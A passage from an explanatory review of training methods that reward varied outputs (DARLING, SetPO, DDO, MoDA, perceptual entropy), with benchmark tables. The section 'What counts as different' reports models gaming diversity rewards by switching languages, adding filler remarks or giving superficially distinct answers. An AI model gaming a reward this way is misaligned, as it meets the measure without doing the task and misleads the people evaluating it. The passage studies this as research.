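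With a flexible policy, large groups and no KL penalty, the share of other answers that differ from *y* under DARLING is 1 − π(*y*), so the adjusted reward of *y* is *r*(*y*)(1 − π(*y*)). Training settles when every output the policy still produces has the same adjusted reward. In the four-route example, that gives 51% D and 49% A, with no clumsy trips. If a prompt has only one good answer, with a reward of 1, and one poor answer, with a reward of 0.3, the policy gives the poor one 23% of the time.

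### Results of the online methods

Li and colleagues trained Llama models on real chat requests and compared DARLING with GRPO and DivPO. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval's win rate measures quality, and NoveltyBench counts how many answers to a prompt have different meanings.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
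| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING did best on both quality and variety, but other choices favoured it. It left out the step in which GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that step, GRPO scored 52.6% on quality, which cuts DARLING's lead from 6.5 points to 2.6. GRPO's variety barely improved, rising from 2.08 distinct answers to 2.28. DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers with the step included, so much of its gain in variety depends on combining the reward for variety with leaving out the step. The classifier used in training was also trained on the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's own, so the test measures something very close to what the model was trained to do.

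Mathematics is a more independent test because a program checks the answers. On four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING averaged 26.9% on pass@1 and 61.0% on pass@128, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% with GRPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were 1.9 and 10.2 points. Rewarding variety can therefore improve accuracy on the first attempt as well, perhaps because it helps the model find solutions during training.

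SetPO's results support the same conclusion. Adding it to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 on six sets of mathematics problems from 47.2% to 52.8%. Li and colleagues also tested SetPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With groups of seven answers in training, the number of problems solved in at least two ways rose from 351 to 415. Among those problems, the average number of different correct solutions rose from 2.3 to 3.5.

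Hamid and colleagues tested their method on four BabyAI tasks, in which an agent in a small grid world follows instructions such as finding a ball or opening a door. They counted two attempts as different if the agent visited different sets of rooms. Their method had a higher success rate than the standard algorithms PPO and REINFORCE on all four tasks. In a task about picking up objects, it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 33% for PPO and 40% for REINFORCE. An exploration bonus narrowed the gap, and REINFORCE with the bonus did slightly better than their method on one task.

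The varied policies also did better when the researchers started the agent in a different room. On the simplest BabyAI task, the polychromic policy succeeded in 61% of these trials, compared with 41% for REINFORCE and 21% for PPO. The method works best in environments that developers can reset to an earlier state, because it needs several attempts from the same point.

### Several ways to finish a task

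*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, which take a series of actions. An agent shopping for a laptop charger might search by brand or filter by price. If it has learned only one of these strategies, it can get stuck when a page is blocked.

Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) starts with a successful run and returns to a decision in the middle. A larger model suggests other actions at that point and plays each one to the end. This produces several actions for the same situation, each labelled as a success or a failure. DDO trains the agent to prefer successes to failures, as DPO does. For two successful actions *u* and *v*, it aims for the ratio

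$$\frac{\pi(u)}{\pi(v)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If the reference policy splits its probability 80–20 between them, the α of 0.5 used in the main experiments gives a 67–33 split. DDO thus combines within-group comparisons with a target distribution.

Ko and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on two kinds of grid game and an online shop. Every method used the same branching data, and the table shows averages across the three benchmarks. The last column is the number of different successful strategies divided by the number of attempts.

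| Method | Success rate | Distinct successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DivPO, by frequency | 67% | 0.32 |
| DivPO, by probability | 69% | 0.33 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |

To allow for the extra chances a more successful agent has, we can divide the last column by the success rate. The result is about 0.55 before preference training, 0.46 for DPO and 0.53 for DDO. On this rough measure, DDO kept most of the model's original variety, while DPO lost more of it.

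The researchers also replaced one action in the middle of successful BabyAI runs and let the agent continue. DDO recovered 75.2% of the time, the frequency version of DivPO 70.1% and DPO 69.7%. Sampling DPO's outputs at a higher temperature was a surprisingly good alternative for increasing variety. It raised distinct successes per attempt to 0.39 and lowered the success rate by only one point, to 67%. DDO's clearest advantage over this simple method is its higher success rate.

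### Assigning a role to each answer

Varied answers are unhelpful when someone wants a single fact, so *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes the variety optional. Its method, MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), trains the model to answer the same prompt differently in each of six numbered roles, assigned by an instruction such as "You are role 3". Without the instruction, the model can be used as usual.

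The reward for each answer combines a quality score, a diversity bonus and penalties for excessive length, switching languages and bad formatting. The bonus is the distance in meaning between the answer and the nearest of the other five, so one very strange answer can't make the whole group look varied. An answer gets the bonus only if it reaches a quality threshold, which depends on how well the original model answered the same prompt.

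When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, MoDA named 40 different shades, while the original model named 18. The researchers also compared MoDA with their own versions of DivPO and DARLING, all starting from Qwen3-8B. The first two columns average four tests of variety, and general ability is the average score on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Embedding distance | Discriminator score | General ability |
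|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.164 | 0.427 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 0.453 | 66.2% |
| DARLING, its original data source | 0.229 | 0.439 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, MoDA's data | 0.312 | 0.477 | 57.9% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 0.482 | 73.2% |

MoDA has a large lead in variety when measured by embedding distance, which its training also rewards. It is barely ahead of DARLING when measured by the discriminator, a classifier trained to predict whether one text implies another. The variety tests used role instructions for every method, although only MoDA had trained with them. Most of MoDA's gain in general ability came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

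DARLING scored slightly below the starting model in general ability here, and clearly below it with MoDA's data. In DARLING's own paper, quality rose. The two papers used different base models and mostly different tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that DARLING's gains in quality may not carry over to every model.

### What counts as different

How well a diversity reward works depends on how it defines a difference. In one of DARLING's examples, a user asks for a single shop for a leather wallet, with no reasoning. The original model answered "Amazon" four times. The trained model suggested Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy. Li and colleagues call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, but both give the shopper the same recommendation. All four answers also include several lines of explanation, despite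 the user's request.

Counting rooms can also miss useful differences between paths. In the four-route example, it would separate the direct route from the detour, as intended, if they pass through different rooms. But it would treat two paths through the same rooms as the same, even if only one avoids the grey regions.

A policy can also score well on a diversity measure without giving usefully different answers. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. In mathematics, the model often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its average pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below the 23.4% for GRPO with no diversity reward. On chat requests, the sequence count improved the AlpacaEval score about as much as the classifier did, but the model gave only 3.59 distinct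 answers, compared with 5.49 with the classifier.

A measure of meaning is harder to game, but it can still be gamed. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that quality sometimes fell when training had no penalty for mixing languages, even though the diversity bonus required a minimum quality score. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's roles named six different books, but four of the titles contain "night", and *The Night Fire* probably doesn't appear often in such lists.

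How quality is defined also matters. These methods use a single reward function and, unlike SDPO, do not use information about who prefers which answer, so a minority's favourite can fall below the quality threshold, as it can with a uniform target.

### Setting the weight on variety

A developer also has to decide how much quality to give up for variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* tried adding a diversity score to the reward. A weight of 1 increased variety only modestly, while weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more but made the model less accurate when it used its roles. When variety was the only reward, this accuracy collapsed.

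DARLING multiplies the two scores to avoid choosing a weight. In its tests, multiplication gave a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than addition, 55.2% against 53.2%, and similar variety. But multiplication still implies a weight, which depends on where zero is set, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. In the four-route example, with a classifier that treats all four routes as different, adding 1 to every score would raise DARLING's long-run share of clumsy trips from zero to 16%.

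Training that rewards variety sometimes lowers average quality, though it didn't in the mathematics results. On ArenaHard's difficult prompts, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO won 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Hamid and colleagues had a model look for triangles in networks, and their method found more distinct triangles than PPO but made slightly more mistakes.

MoDA caused larger drops in quality in some cases. With written reasoning switched on, its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When the researchers trained another model, GLM-4-9B, the score fell from 4.14 to 2.70. They attribute part of this second drop to a reward model that favours long answers, because GLM had begun to add needless introductions. Removing these introductions raised the score to 3.30, still well below the original 4.14.

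### Constant entropy and similar images

An entropy bonus might seem to avoid the need to define a difference, since it rewards randomness of any kind. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, show why this doesn't work for a common kind of image generator, the flow-matching model. Such a model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over many steps. During reinforcement learning, each step moves the picture towards a mean that the model calculates and then adds a fixed amount of noise. If the picture has *d* dimensions and the noise has variance *v*, the entropy of one step is

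$$H = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\,v).$$

The formula for each step's entropy doesn't include the mean. Suppose half the starting noise leads to portraits facing left and half to portraits facing right. Training could change the means so that every portrait faces left, without changing the entropy of any step. The entropy of the finished pictures would fall, but researchers have no practical way to calculate it.

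Tan and colleagues observed this mismatch while training the image model FLUX.dev. To address it, they include perceptual entropy in the reward with a weight λ. Perceptual entropy measures the spread in the features that an image encoder extracts from the partly finished pictures. The table shows PickScore, a prediction of how much people will like an image, and the Vendi score for 100 images per prompt.

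| Training | PickScore | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.226 | 5.14 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 2.82 |
| With an ordinary entropy bonus | 0.240 | 2.74 |
| With perceptual entropy, λ = 0.05 | 0.240 | 4.10 |
| With perceptual entropy, λ = 0.10 | 0.235 | 6.41 |

The ordinary bonus did not improve visible variety. Perceptual entropy restored much of it, and at the higher weight the images became more varied than before training, but nearly half of the improvement in PickScore was lost. The Vendi scores come from a different image encoder than the one used in training, so the added variety isn't just a result of optimising the training measure. A related penalty with a weight of 0.03 beat Flow-GRPO on both measures, with a PickScore of 0.246 and a Vendi score of 3.61, but left the images less varied than before training.
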